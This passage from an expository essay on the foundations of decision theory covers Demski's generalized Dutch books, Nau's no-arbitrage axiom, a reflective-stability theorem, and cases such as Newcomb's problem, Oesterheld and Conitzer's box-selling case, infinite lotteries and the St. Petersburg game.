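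Hammond himself writes that arguments like this theorem "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", but that in light of them its critics must explain how to choose in a sequence of decisions as well as in one-shot problems. That is a fair demand, and McClennen's account of resolute choice is one attempt to meet it.

### Demski's game with a bookmaker

Demski wanted a proof that justifies each step by showing how to exploit anyone who rejects it. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017), he arrives at a version of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which has no separate lists of options, states and outcomes. It treats "I take the bus", "traffic is heavy" and "I arrive late" all as propositions, which the agent ranks by how much she wants them to be true.

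In Demski's game, the agent always holds a proposition, an amount of money and some contracts, each of which pays a sum if a particular proposition is true. The bookmaker makes a series of offers, and she chooses one item from each. Every offer includes what she already holds. If she likes several items equally, he chooses for her. After the last offer, he tests propositions one at a time. Each test reveals whether the proposition is true, makes what she holds more specific and settles the contracts that depend on that proposition.

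Demski defines regret by comparing her final position with what she would have had if she had refused every offer:

- If she holds the same proposition after trading as she did at the start, she has regret when refusing would have left her at least as well off after the same tests with the same results.
- If she has traded for a different proposition, her choice may have changed the results of the tests. She then has regret only when her final position is no better than any result she could have had by refusing.

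Regret is strict if refusing would have been better in the relevant comparison, not just as good. The bookmaker has a generalized Dutch book if the agent has regret however the game turns out, and strict regret in at least one case. When her proposition stays the same, this means that refusing everything weakly dominates what she did. The requirement applies to her dispositions, because nobody has to actually play the game with her.

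The first theorem is that an agent's choices from larger sets follow from her choices between pairs. Suppose she would take A from a set that also contains B, even though she prefers B to A. The bookmaker gives her B, offers her the whole set so that she swaps B for A, and then charges her to switch back. The second theorem is that her preferences are transitive, and its proof is the standard money pump.

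The third theorem is Jeffrey's averaging condition. If A and B can't both be true, the value of "A or B" must lie between the values of A and B. Suppose Alice prefers an apple to an orange, but likes "an apple or an orange" more than either. The bookmaker gives her an apple, and she pays a cent to swap it for "an apple or an orange". He then tests which fruit it is. She ends up with an apple or an orange, less a cent, and either is worse than the apple she started with. If she instead values "an apple or an orange" below both fruits, he starts her with that and charges her a cent to switch to an orange.

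For the fourth theorem, Demski defines the probability of a proposition as the value of a contract that pays $1 if the proposition is true. He then derives the probability axioms using Dutch books much like de Finetti's. He also proves that every proposition that could be true has a positive probability. If the agent gave such a proposition a probability of 0, she would give away a contract on it and lose $1 if it turned out to be true.

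The fifth theorem links probability to value. If A and B can't both be true,

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, suppose one of A and B must be true, each has probability 1/2, and A is worth $10 more to the agent than B. Then "A or B" should be worth $5 more than B, but she values it at $7 more. The bookmaker starts her with B and offers to replace it with "A or B", for a fee of $1 and a contract that makes her pay $10 if A is true. She values this at $7 − $5 − $1 = $1 more than B, so she accepts. If A is true, she ends up with A less $11, and if B is true, she ends up with B less $1. Either way, she is $1 worse off than if she had kept B.

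Conversely, a final theorem shows that any agent whose preferences among propositions fit the formula can extend them to money and contracts in a way that no generalized Dutch book can exploit.

Demski uses surreal numbers for the values and probabilities in these theorems. This very large number system includes the ordinary numbers and also infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. He needs a system like this because he doesn't assume continuity. The resulting values aren't unique, since they depend on an arbitrary ordering he uses to construct them.

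### What Demski assumes along the way

Completeness again comes from requiring the agent to always pick at least one item. Demski thinks "the agent has to make a choice" is a decent justification for this requirement. As in Hammond's argument, a forced choice doesn't by itself exclude preferential gaps. The money pump for transitivity excludes them here, because the bookmaker chooses whenever the agent has no strict preference.

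He assumes a highly idealised form of money. More is always better, and adding the same sum to every item never changes a choice. The agent will pay some small amount to satisfy any strict preference, and a large enough sum outweighs any preference. She must also value each contract independently of her money and her other contracts, and one proof requires fractional and negative numbers of contracts.

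Demski shows that these assumptions, taken alone, don't restrict what the agent may want. Any choices among propositions are consistent with this kind of money if some sums may be infinitely large or small. But the assumption that contracts have independent values is the package principle again, and it makes the agent neutral about risk in this imaginary currency. Demski suggests that money makes good behaviour "contagious". If she values one thing this regularly and can trade it for everything else, he can extend the regularity to all her preferences. An agent who cares about risk as Buchak describes has no reason to treat any currency this way.

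Demski was uneasy about the result. He had changed the assumptions about money to make the proofs work, and wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory. He also thought that an agent who must choose as if she had forgotten her earlier choices can't fully understand the game she is playing. He later pointed to work by John Quiggin in which the bookmaker has to keep all his earlier offers open. This blocks the money-pump argument for transitivity, and the agent may then use different utility functions for different sets of options, provided that sets with the same best achievable outcome share a function. A year after this proof, he preferred Wald's theorem, which doesn't need a bookmaker.

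### Nau's single axiom

Demski assumes that the contracts have the same value to the agent however rich or poor she turns out to be. Robert Nau, who also developed a theory of incomplete preferences, works out how much still follows without this assumption. He treats the absence of arbitrage as the only axiom of rationality, where an arbitrage is a Dutch book made up of small gambles.

The main theorem closely resembles de Finetti's. Let g₁, …, gₘ be the gambles she accepts, where gᵢ(s) is her gain or loss in state s, and suppose there are finitely many states. If she will also accept any sum of these gambles with non-negative multiples, she is safe from arbitrage if and only if there is a probability distribution π such that

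π(s₁)·gᵢ(s₁) + … + π(sₙ)·gᵢ(sₙ) ≥ 0 for every gamble gᵢ.

The proof uses a separating hyperplane, like the one that gave Alice her prices for fruit. If the agent maximises expected utility, π(s) is proportional to P(s) multiplied by the utility of an extra dollar in state s, so π need not represent her beliefs.

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance that her house will burn down, and an extra dollar would be worth five times as much to her after a fire. Her π for a fire is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 4.8%, so she will pay up to 4.8 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the house burns down. Someone who thinks the chance of a fire is 4.8%, and values a dollar equally in both states, would pay the same price. Economists therefore call π a risk-neutral probability. Small bets reveal only the product of the probability of a state and the value of an extra dollar in it, so more bets of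 this size cannot separate the two.

Nau accepts this consequence, which also lets him apply the axiom to groups. If two people have different values of π for some event, a third person can buy tickets from one and sell them to the other at a profit. A market without arbitrage therefore has one π that fits everyone's prices, even if the traders disagree about what will happen.

The axiom leaves more undetermined than the split between probability and utility. Many distributions may fit an agent who accepts only a few gambles. Since the theorem concerns small gambles, π describes only her attitudes near her present position, just as Alice's prices applied only to small changes in her basket. An agent can therefore violate the sure-thing principle when the stakes are large, even if her prices for small gambles allow no arbitrage. Of the proofs in this section, Nau's stays closest to dominance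 and has the weakest conclusion.

### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, the 2026 post about a leader and her successor, drops both money and dominance. Its author wanted a premise that doesn't presuppose that the agent is trying to get more of anything. Stated exactly, the two axioms are:

1. Consequentialism. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, with one lottery for each action. The agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on this list.
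2. Reflective stability. A leader picks a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios, with probabilities that don't depend on the leader's pick. If some available successor would produce the same lottery as the leader in every scenario, the leader's pick must have the same overall result as choosing that successor.

The first axiom permits strange behaviour, such as always taking the first action, or taking whichever action has an expected value closest to 12. The second axiom rules out aiming for 12. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. In one, the actions yield 11 and 5, and in the other, every action yields 20. The leader would take 11 in the first scenario, so a successor who acts like her would average 15.5. A successor who would take 5 would average 12.5, which is closer to 12, so the leader appoints someone who behaves differently from her.

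The general proof begins with two scenarios in which the leader would choose lotteries L₁ and L₂. Suppose she could have shifted the probabilities of the outcomes by some amount d in the first scenario, getting L₁ + d, and by the opposite amount in the second, getting L₂ − d. The post constructs two situations:

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios 1 and 2 equally likely | Like the leader: (L₁ + L₂)/2 | Takes L₂ − d in scenario 2: (L₁ + L₂ − d)/2 |
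| Scenario 1, or a scenario where every action yields L₂ − d, equally likely | Takes L₁ + d in scenario 1: (L₁ + L₂)/2 | Like the leader: (L₁ + L₂ − d)/2 |

The leader faces the same two lotteries in the same order in both situations, but the successor who resembles her is the first candidate in one and the second in the other. By the first axiom, she therefore can't have opposite shifts available in any two scenarios.

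The two scenarios can also be identical, so she can never choose a lottery from which she could move in either of two opposite directions. The lotteries she can reach form a shape with corners, and she must choose a corner. This excludes the mother who prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to Abigail or Benjamin, because her coin toss lies halfway between two corners. The post then shows that the available shifts form a convex set, which allows a hyperplane to separate them from their opposites and determine the utilities.

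The "expected utility maximiser" in this theorem differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent in how she treats ties. If two lotteries tie on the first utility function, the leader must break the tie with a second one, then a third, and so on. With n outcomes there are n − 1 utility functions in all, each at right angles to the others, so she is never indifferent between two different lotteries. With three or more outcomes, she therefore violates continuity. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser satisfies the second axiom only if she breaks all her ties in this way. Conversely, every consequentialist who chooses like this is reflectively stable. The theorem requires finitely many outcomes and takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it doesn't remove the circularity between probability and utility.

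The ticket holder again shows how much the central premise assumes. Suppose she appoints someone who has a 2/3 chance of facing the choice between a sure $1 million and a coin toss for $3 million, and who otherwise gets nothing. If she faced that choice herself, she would take the sure million. But she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, so she appoints someone who will toss the coin. She fails to be reflectively stable only because reflective stability requires her to appoint someone who would choose as she would at that later point. She has a reason to reject this requirement, since she gets the prospect she wants and loses nothing by violating it.

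The post concedes that people choose successors no more often than they meet money pumps. Its author hopes that something similar applies to thought, since adopting a plan is a little like choosing who you will be when you carry it out. The post also lists reasons for doubt, including that people can have preferences about their own thoughts.

One reader argued that the first axiom is either trivial or false, depending on what counts as an outcome. In Jeffrey's theory, an outcome includes the action that led to it, so a choice trivially depends only on outcomes. If outcomes are only what an action causes, the axiom excludes someone who wants to climb a mountain for the sake of climbing it. The author replied that the theorem needs every combination of actions and lotteries to be possible, so actions can't be part of outcomes. The author said that climbing a mountain should instead count as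 an outcome, and that actions are something more basic, such as signals to the muscles. The reader answered that someone who has just got off a long flight may simply want to move her legs. The author had already accepted that the theorem doesn't hold for an agent who cares about her actions in themselves, and that theorems about behaviour alone can't fully describe what people value.

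## Cases in which dominance misleads or conflicts with expected utility

Most of the derivations so far assume that the agent's choice has no bearing on which state is true, and that she faces finitely many bets and outcomes. If her choice does bear on the state, following dominance can lead her to choose a plainly bad option. With infinitely many bets or outcomes, an agent can obey the probability axioms, maximise expected utility and still follow a dominated plan.

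### A student and her exam

Suppose passing an exam is worth 10 to a student, and an evening of study costs her 1.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

A student reasons that not studying is better by 1 whether she passes or fails, so she doesn't study. But this comparison holds the result fixed, and studying makes a pass more likely. If she has a 0.9 chance of passing when she studies and 0.2 when she doesn't, studying is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Seidenfeld says that dominance "carries no force" in problems of this form, and he excludes such problems from his theory.

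The usual repair is to choose states that the agent can't influence. Here they specify what would happen under each choice:

| | Passes either way | Passes only if she studies | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Neither option dominates the other now. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected values are again 8 and 2.

Savage's theorem requires states of this kind. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, his states describe only matters outside the agent's control, and his agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts. Wald's theorem also assumes that one prior applies to every plan. The student's mistake therefore doesn't affect either theorem, but it shows that there are limits on what can count as a state.

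### Newcomb's problem

Sometimes an agent can't influence the state, but her choice is evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box A contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor has already put the million in B if and only if he predicted that she would take only B.

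| | Predicted "only B" | Predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both is $1,000 better in each column. But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Using the probability of each prediction given her choice, the expected payoffs are

- only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

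Evidential decision theory ranks options by these conditional expectations, so it recommends taking only B, as it would for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. Causal decision theory uses only the probabilities of what the agent can't influence. If she thinks B contains the million with probability q, taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

Causal decision theorists apply the dominance principle only when the choice has no causal influence on the state. Evidential decision theorists also require that the choice give no evidence about the state. Both restrictions block the student's argument, because studying causes passing and is evidence of it.

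A strong argument for the causal restriction is that a friend who could see into box B would advise the agent to take both boxes, whether he saw a million dollars or nothing. Evidential decision theorists can point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz grants this, though he defends taking both. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor offered less to the people who took both, and that they did as well as they could with what was in the boxes.

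Evidential decision theory has awkward cases too. If box B in Newcomb's problem is also transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay beforehand to bind herself to taking only B, but once she sees the contents she takes both. In another well-known case, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. The theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, merely because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene.

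Savage's and Wald's theorems can't settle this dispute. They support taking both boxes if the two columns above are suitable states, but evidential decision theorists deny that they are. Demski's derivation of Jeffrey's theory bears on the dispute more directly, and its formula values "I take only B" at $990,000 because it averages over the ways that proposition could be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that causal decision theorists can keep Jeffrey's framework and use a different rule for choosing, but then they need a reason not to choose the proposition with the highest value.

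### Two boxes for a dollar each

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists get as much money as they can, given what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct cases where they give money away. In one, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

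| | Predicted "box 1" | Predicted "box 2" | Predicted "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At most one box is empty, so the buyer's probabilities of finding money in each box add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For a causal decision theorist, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys a box. But whichever box he buys contains money only 25% of the time, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, while an evidential decision theorist buys neither box and loses nothing.

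No option in the table dominates another, and the two theories disagree about which average matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that produces a sure loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he foresees that he will buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. Refusing both offers would have cost him nothing, so his plan is strictly dominated. (To meet the objection that the seller knows more than the buyer, someone else can make the prediction and fill the boxes.)

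The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict a good causal decision theorist. If she is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10 instead of $3, the buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. They also note that a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. With $3 at stake, a buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict would gain 50 cents on average, but she could leave both boxes empty whenever she sees him toss one.

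Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends the causal view differently. He thinks a choice must maximise expected utility by the credences the agent has when she makes it. A buyer about to choose box 1 should expect it to be empty and prefer box 2, and vice versa. If she is about to buy neither, she should expect money in both. So she should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how she will resolve her indecision, she expects a profit and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the predictor can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz says it might then be reasonable to pay 20 cents to avoid a mistake she expects to make. This defence blocks the exploitation only when the predictor can't foresee how she will resolve her indecision, but it shows that the sure loss depends on a particular version of causal decision theory.

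A causal decision theorist could also choose among whole plans. Refusing everything dominates paying on Monday, so he keeps his 20 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would still buy a box if he faced only Tuesday's choice. They add that if he follows the plan he would have preferred at the start, his answer to Newcomb's problem can depend on whether he made a trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor observed him.

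Caution can also prevent the loss. Under gamma-maximin, a buyer who thinks either box could be the empty one judges each purchase by its worst expected value and buys neither, though he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is the same kind of caution that Elga's two bets made look irrational. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* appeals to risk aversion in a closely related case. With Buchak's r(p) = p² and even odds on each box, buying is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the buyer declines. He would buy if he became more than about 58% confident that a particular box contained money.

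Dmitri Gallow's example, which Schwarz discusses in the same post, makes the conflict sharper. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. A predictor who never errs has put nothing in the box he predicts she will end up with, $100 in the next one and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose she has taken A:

| | Predicted to keep A | Predicted to swap for B |
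|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Pay $60 and swap for B | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in each column, so a causal decision theorist swaps and ends up $60 poorer. Yet taking B at the start and keeping it would have been $60 better than taking A and swapping, whatever the prediction. Swapping is therefore the dominant option in the single choice, but it completes a dominated plan.

Gallow compares the agent at different times to separate people in a tragedy of the commons, where individually rational choices lead to a bad result for everyone. Schwarz doubts the comparison because the agent's earlier and later selves want the same total. He thinks the set-up favours evidential decision theorists, as Newcomb's problem does, by giving a worse box at the start to people who will swap. That explains why the causal decision theorist ends up poorer, but not why she should follow a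 plan she considers inferior. A causal decision theorist who accepts Gustafsson's ban on paying for what she could have had for free must explain why the ban doesn't apply here.

### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

Infinite cases cause trouble even when the agent's choice has no bearing on the state. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every positive whole number, and an agent thinks each ticket is equally likely to win. If she gave each ticket the same positive credence, however small, her credences for some finite set of tickets would add up to more than 1. If credences are real numbers, she must therefore give each ticket a credence of 0, although she is certain that one will win. Her credences satisfy the three probability axioms, since the third covers only finite sums, but they violate countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of exclusive propositions.

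She will give away a promise to pay $1 if a particular number wins. If a bookmaker collects one promise for every number, she receives nothing and pays $1 whichever number wins. *How to choose a natural number at random?* presents a version, due to Bartha, that covers other violations of countable additivity. For example, if her credences in the separate tickets add up to 0.4, she receives 40 cents and still pays $1. No finite set of these bets guarantees a loss, because a number outside the set might win.

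De Finetti knew about this book and thought the lottery was legitimate. *Beyond finite additivity* explains that he counted credences as incoherent only if a finite set of bets could guarantee a loss. Howson (2014) defends him in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* and argues that the usual objection from coherence is mistaken, but Jon Williamson regards the infinite book as a decisive argument for countable additivity.

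The infinite book is a weaker argument for countable additivity than it seems, because countably additive credences don't protect an agent from every infinite book either. Suppose a positive integer is chosen, with probability 1/2ⁿ of being n. For each k, the agent accepts a bet that wins 2ᵏ⁻¹ dollars if the number is above k, loses the same amount if it is exactly k, and pays nothing if it is below k. The first two possibilities are equally likely, so each bet is fair. If the number is n, she wins 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 dollars on the earlier bets and loses 2ⁿ⁻¹ on bet n, so she loses $1 overall whatever the number is.

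A defender of countable additivity can exclude this book by requiring the total price of all the tickets to be finite. Each of these bets is equivalent to buying one ticket for 50 cents and selling another for 50 cents, so the total prices of the tickets bought and of the tickets sold are both infinite. The lottery book meets the requirement because its tickets are free. Countably additive agents are safe under this restriction, since it allows the expected values of infinitely many bets to be added. But the package principle now has to cover infinitely many bets, and someone who doubted it for three has even more reason to doubt it here.

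Giving up countable additivity also creates problems. Suppose the agent and a friend each draw a number from separate fair lotteries of this kind, and the higher number wins a prize. Before looking, she considers her chances equal to his. But whatever number she sees, only finitely many numbers are as low or lower, so she becomes certain that his is higher and will pay to swap. She can foresee this before she looks. Howson accepts that rejecting countable additivity has counter-intuitive consequences, but argues that the one that most resembles a paradox is not a real paradox. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* keeps the equal chances and rejects only the step that sets each to 0.

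It is also hard to see what evidence could decide between the two views. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) describes finitely additive probabilities on which an endless series of trials is certain to include a success, though each trial has probability 0 of success. For any finite number of trials, these probabilities and the hypothesis that success never occurs both give a success probability 0.

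Dutch books with finitely many bets establish only finite additivity. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, the well-known accuracy arguments and Savage's theorem also need an extra assumption to establish more than finite additivity. Easwaran's argument needs countable additivity because, without it, his swap rule can conflict with strict dominance.

### Dominated ties in Savage's theory

Savage didn't require probabilities to be countably additive, and Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, finds his reason for this inconclusive. Without countable additivity, an option's payoff can improve by 1/n in every state n while its expected utility stays the same, as an earlier example showed.

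*Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima*, a post by Li on joint work with Jingni Yang, argues that Savage can't avoid such ties. Savage treats every set of states as an event, and his axioms imply that each single state has probability 0. The post derives that some event with positive probability divides into an infinite sequence of parts, each with probability 0. An act can then improve on a sure payoff on every part, by amounts that shrink towards 0. The gains on any finite number of parts add nothing to expected utility, and the gains on the rest can be made as small as we like, so the act has the same expected utility as the sure payoff. With uncountably many states, the proof also assumes the axiom of constructibility, an additional axiom of set theory.

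The result is narrower than the post's title suggests. The improved option must have infinitely many possible payoffs, since Peter Wakker proved in 1993 that strict dominance holds when there are finitely many. The agent is also only indifferent between the options, so she doesn't have to choose the worse one. *Savage Without Monotonicity* says that countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom or a restriction on the available options would each prevent the problem. Countable additivity generally means giving up Savage's assumption that every set of states has a probability. Li is reluctant to give that up for an artificial agent, because it should be able to evaluate any option.

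Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, remove the ties by enlarging the number system. De Finetti's coherence rules out an option only if another beats it by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Improvements of 1/n have no positive minimum, so coherence doesn't rule out the worse option. Pedersen and Alexander replace his condition with one that can require respect for weak dominance. They prove that complete preferences over a suitable range of gambles satisfy the new condition exactly when some generalised expected value represents them. The 1/n improvement then has a positive but infinitesimal value. Their theory needs neither continuity nor a limit on utilities, so it also covers the next case.

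### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game, as before, pays 2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the name to the journal in which Daniel Bernoulli discussed it. If the prizes are utilities, the expected utility of a ticket is

(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every prize is finite. An agent whose utilities have no upper limit may face such a game. She prefers a fresh ticket to any prize she could win, even after paying a fee of one unit. If her first ticket pays 2²⁰, or about a million, she will exchange it for a new one that has roughly one chance in half a million of paying as much.

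Suppose a trader lets an agent choose one of two independent tickets. He reveals the prize on her ticket, then offers her the other ticket in exchange for that prize plus one unit.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the first and keep its prize | first prize |
| Choose the second and keep its prize | second prize |
| Choose the first, then swap | second prize, less 1 |
| Choose the second, then swap | first prize, less 1 |

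She will swap whichever ticket she chooses. Each of the last two plans is one unit worse in every state than a plan she could have followed. Foresight doesn't help, because she expects to swap in either case. Gustafsson's exemption for endless sequences of offers doesn't apply, because she makes only two choices.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, trace the problem to a violation of the sure-thing principle. Before she knows the first ticket's prize, she prefers that ticket, but whatever the prize turns out to be, she would then rather have the second ticket less one unit. Maximising expected utility rules out such a reversal when there are finitely many possible prizes, but not when there are infinitely many. Russell and Isaacs argue that infinite utilities aren't the cause, because the problem arises whenever a gamble can't have the same value as any possible outcome.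 They compare such agents to people who violate expected utility theory in more ordinary cases.

This is a problem for the usual argument for independence. In Gustafsson's example, the holder of the die ticket paid a dollar because she would reverse her preference after a good roll. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utilities reverses hers after every possible result. She also violates continuity. In Seidenfeld's example, she prefers the ticket with infinite expected utility to a sure 2, and a sure 2 to a sure 1, but she also prefers any chance of that ticket, however small, with 1 otherwise, to a sure 2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids both problems because it covers only lotteries over finitely many outcomes.

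### Bounding utility or restricting dominance

One remedy is to limit how much utility any outcome can have. If no prize counts for more than 1,024 units, the first ten terms of a ticket's expected utility add up to 10 and the rest add up to 1, so the ticket is worth 11. After the fee it is worth 10, so she exchanges prizes of 2, 4 and 8 and keeps anything larger, and her plan is no longer dominated. Savage's axioms already require utility to be bounded. *On rereading Savage* (2021) states his theorem as an equivalence between the axioms and maximising the expectation of a bounded utility function with finitely additive probabilities.

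Bounding utility also has a drawback. Suppose utility can approach 1 but never exceed it, having nothing is worth 0, and the agent has something worth 0.999. She will refuse any gamble with a 0.2% chance of leaving her with nothing, no matter how good the other result would be, because the gamble is worth at most 0.998. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories with this consequence timid. They call a theory reckless if it trades any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of something enormous, and they show that a theory can avoid being either timid or reckless only by giving up transitivity.

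Someone who keeps unbounded utilities can instead restrict dominance by accepting the sure-thing principle only for finite lists of possibilities. Her change of preference is then consistent. But the table of plans uses ordinary statewise dominance, and she still loses a unit in every state. She would also have to stop applying dominance to plans when infinitely many prizes are possible, or stick to the plan of not swapping even though she prefers to swap.

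More refined values for the ticket don't solve this. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the ticket an infinite value in the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers. A half chance of a ticket is then worth half as much as a ticket, but continuity fails. The agent can see in advance that a ticket less one unit is worse than a ticket, but she still values a fresh ticket above every finite prize, so she still swaps.

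Even the principle that equally distributed gambles are equally good comes under pressure. In Seidenfeld's construction, Z is the prize from a St. Petersburg game, and a separate coin determines two more gambles:

| | Separate coin heads | Separate coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

X, Y and Z have the same chances of the same prizes, yet X + Y is always 2 units more than 2Z. If the value of a sum is the sum of the values, X and Y can't both be worth the same as Z. Pedersen and Alexander's expected values add up in this way, so some gambles with the same chances of the same prizes must have different expected values, contrary to Easwaran's swap rule. Easwaran can keep the rule because he doesn't assume that infinite gambles have values that add up.

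Tarsney avoids much of this by using stochastic dominance in place of expected values. A fresh ticket might pay very little, so without background uncertainty it doesn't stochastically dominate a large prize, and the agent may keep the prize. Always swapping is stochastically dominated from the start by never swapping, because it offers the same chances at payoffs one unit lower. This seems the most attractive way to keep unbounded utilities, but it gives up the general claim that higher expected utility makes an option better.

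The problem also arises when many people's interests are at stake. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) shows that statewise dominance can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that whatever is better for everyone is better overall. Here is a simple case, with changes in well-being for infinitely many people across states with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

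| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Person 2 | −2 | +5 | 0 | … |
| Person 3 | 0 | −6 | +13 | … |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | −14 | … |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | … |

In state n, person n gains 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 3 and person n + 1 loses 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. Everyone's expected gain is positive: 1/2 for the first person, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. Yet the total falls by 1 in every state. Limiting how much one person can gain or lose would block this example, but Hong and Russell find the same conflict for many theories besides utilitarianism and many decision rules besides expected value. Harsanyi's theorem, which Demski connected with Wald's, concerns finite groups. In a finite group, the sum of everyone's expected gains equals the expected total, so the conflict can't arise in this way.
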